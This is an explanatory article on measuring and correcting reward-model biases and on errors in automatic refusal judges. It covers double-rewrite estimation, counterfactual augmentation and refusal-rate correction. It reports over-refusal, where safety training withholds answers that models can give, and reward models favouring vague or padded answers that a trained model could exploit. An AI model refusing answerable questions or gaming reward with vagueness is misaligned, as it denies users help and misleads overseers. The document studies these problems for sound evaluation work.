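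Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 prompts safely, and those answers have a mean usefulness of 0.60. Another answers 95 safely, with a mean of 0.55. Safe answers to the remaining prompts could have scored anywhere from 0 to 1, so the first model's average over all 100 prompts could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.68, and the second's from 0.52 to 0.57. The first model's apparent lead of 0.05 could disappear or reverse. It also helps to compare the models on the prompts that both answered safely.

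### Rewriting twice

It is hard to make a pair of answers that differ only in how detailed they are, because a language model that rewrites an answer usually changes other things too. *RATE* (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator; Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by rewriting twice. A language model changes one feature of an answer and then changes it back. The method compares the reward model's scores for the two rewrites, leaving out the original answer. If the rewriter always tidies the grammar, both rewrites have tidy grammar, so the effect of the tidying cancels out.

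Let r be the reward model's score, Re(y, 1) a rewrite of answer y that has the feature, and Re(y, 0) a rewrite that lacks it. For an answer that has the feature to begin with, the estimated effect is

δ = r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0))

For an answer that lacks it, the estimated effect is

δ = r(Re(y, 1)) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The average of δ over all answers estimates the feature's effect on the score. Averaging the two groups separately is also useful, because cutting detail from a full answer may lower the score more than adding detail to a short one raises it.

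Reber and colleagues tested the method on film reviews by estimating how starting with a vowel, which should not matter, affects a review's score. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and fixed the typos without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. When GPT-4o changed the opening back, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer, zero. Across the whole dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly negative.

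The proof that the method works needs two conditions, and safety data can break both.

The method requires the rewriter's side effects to be the same in both directions. This may not hold for length, because a model asked to lengthen an answer may add a useful fact, then drop it when asked to shorten the answer. If the fact raises the score by 0.3 points, the method wrongly attributes those 0.3 points to length.

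The side effects must also add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. For example, if neat formatting adds 0.5 points to a detailed answer and nothing to a one-line refusal, the estimated effect of detail will be 0.5 points too high.

Some features make no sense for some texts. When told to make a neutral question about folding clothes more negative, the rewriter produced a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size." A rewriter with safety training might also refuse to restore dangerous steps. People have to read a sample of the rewrites to confirm that the right feature changed. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tries to limit unintended changes by quoting the passages that show a feature and telling the rewriter to change as little else as possible.

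RATE gave much smaller effects for length in several leading reward models than a simple comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from the simpler method.

### Flattery, fluff and fog

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* uses double rewriting to compare models' preferences with people's on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. It tests each feature with 100 queries. The queries for length, lists and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. A language model wrote the sycophancy queries, which state an opinion. The vagueness queries are research questions about language processing, and people wrote 78 of them.

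For each query, GPT-4o produced one answer with more of the feature and one with less. Three people judged each pair. The researchers compared the majority verdicts with the choices of four reward models, all trained on the same public preference data, and three language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

Models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. On average, the reward models favoured answers that had a given feature (a correlation of +0.36 between the feature's presence and their choices), while people slightly disliked them (−0.12). The reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, and people did in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%.

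The imbalance in the training data was often small. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. The researchers conclude that training can amplify such imbalances, though this part of the study is observational.

Some of the disagreement is noise in the human verdicts. The paper's agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as ⅔, and leaves out ties and three-way splits. The score for length was 71.9%, so the judges were unanimous on only about 16% of the remaining pairs. For vagueness it was 85.7%, so they were unanimous on about 57%.

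Vagueness is the measured trait closest to the bland safe answer. The reward models scored the vaguer answer higher in about 61% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in more than half. In one example, people preferred an answer that described particular models and methods, but the reward model gave a higher score to a list of broad headings such as "Data Utilization" and "Ongoing Challenges." A reward model with this bias could score a reply to the fireworks prompt that recommends caution, planning and professional advice above one that names the relevant standards and the figures to request.

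The evidence doesn't yet show that reward models prefer vague answers on safety prompts. The rewriting instruction asked for many broad claims, whereas a bland safe answer often makes only a few. The vague answer in the example is also formatted as a list, and the reward models preferred list-formatted answers in 89.5% of the pairs that tested formatting, so their preference for vague answers may come partly from a preference for lists. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions needed expertise, while crowdworkers judged the rest. A safety version of the test should use harmful prompts, keep the formatting the same and have judges who don't know the hypothesis.

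### Repairing the reward models

The researchers repaired the reward models with counterfactual augmentation, which adds pairs that run against the correlation. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, leaving the chosen answer unchanged. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these new pairs per feature. For lists and jargon, they also included a few ordinary pairs.

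Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test, stayed about the same. The table gives the change for each feature in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in how often models prefer the answer with the feature | Change in disagreement with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
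| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would produce. For lists and sycophancy, disagreement between the reward models and people may even have risen. The models' preference for lists had been about as strong as people's, and their preference for flattery somewhat weaker, so reducing these preferences overcorrected, which is a known risk of counter-correlated pairs.

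GPT-4o rewrote both answers in each test pair, so a general dislike of edited text cannot explain the gains. But the training and test pairs were made with the same rewriting instructions, so the reward models may have learned to avoid GPT-4o's particular kind of vagueness. Pairs from a different rewriter would test that.

Training on length, jargon and vagueness together also worked. The models' preference for the vaguer answer fell from about 61% to 38.5%, and RewardBench scores dropped by about 0.9%.

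### From scores to behaviour

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tests reward models but does not use the repaired ones to train a language model. *Reward Bias Substitution* shows why that step matters. It trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with a penalty on length. As the penalty rose, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, and scores on a multiple-choice test did not change. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels.

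The paper also proves that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful repair from one that overcorrects or moves the bias to another feature. The proof uses cases that have identical test results and differ only in the starting language model. These models write different answers, so training with the same reward model can change them in different ways.

A developer therefore has to check what the language model writes after training, or at least which answers the reward model picks from a batch. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends running this check on at least two starting models from different families and measuring features that the repair did not target, including length, confidence and sycophancy. For safety, developers should also measure refusals, apologies and vagueness. The paper surveys 30 published repairs, and none was reported with enough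 information to rule out that the bias had shifted to another feature.

### When the judge is wrong

Usually a program, rather than a person, decides which of the model's answers are refusals. The simplest programs look for stock phrases. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a list of 31 phrases caught only 53 of 94 refusals, because many models declined indirectly. If a developer removes stock phrases from the training data, such a program will count fewer refusals even if the model refuses just as often.

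Trained classifiers can make the opposite mistake. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, the WildGuard classifier agreed with most human annotators on 89.5% of answers. Some of the disputed answers asked for clarification, or stated a limitation and then gave partial help, as safe completions often do. WildGuard counted these answers as refusals.

More detailed labels can help. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) separates refusing from admitting ignorance. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) records what the model did, the reason it gave, and features such as apologies. Its automatic judge agreed with people on the basic action in 95% of cases. But a judge that is reliable on one label can be unreliable on another. The judge in *Blind Refusal* (2026) distinguished help, deflection and refusal very well but reported harm more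 often than human reviewers did.

*How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such errors can matter. The researchers asked 26 models survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa and compared the answers with real survey results. When a model refused a sensitive question, the researchers read off the probabilities it had given to the possible answers. These were closer to the survey results than the answers models gave freely to other sensitive questions. The researchers infer that safety training can block knowledge a model still has.

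Three people checked 500 of the responses that the researchers' automatic judge had labeled refusals and found that 136 (27.2%) contained a real answer. In a typical one, the model said it had no specific data but would guess 3. The researchers then built a rule that agreed well with the human reviewers and applied it to all 218,901 supposed refusals. It flagged 36.5% of them as containing a real answer.

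The main effect, the accuracy advantage of the withheld answers, grew after the correction from 0.025 to 0.030 on a scale from 0 to 1, probably because responses that gave an answer had been diluting it. But on a broader set of 222 sensitive questions, the average advantage was close to zero both before and after.

Models had also refused sensitive questions more often than harmless ones, by 7.3 percentage points on average. The correction reduced this gap to 6.2 points. Most of the reduction came from two models that tend to give long, hedged replies. The gap fell from 20.5 to 1.9 points for FANAR-1.9B and from 27.3 to 11.6 for Aya-Expanse-8B. The human check covered only responses judged to be refusals, so it could not show how many refusals the judge had missed.

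This kind of error is dangerous for comparisons between curt and detailed models, because the judge's mistakes depend on wordiness. A developer should have people check samples of both judged refusals and judged answers, separately for each model, and then compute

corrected refusal rate = (share judged refusals × share of those confirmed) + (share judged answers × share of those that are really refusals)

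Suppose the judge reports a refusal rate of 30% for each of two models, and 2% of the responses it counts as answers are actually refusals. If people confirm 98% of the refusals it reports for the curt model but only 60% of those for the wordy model, the corrected refusal rates are 30.8% and 19.4%.
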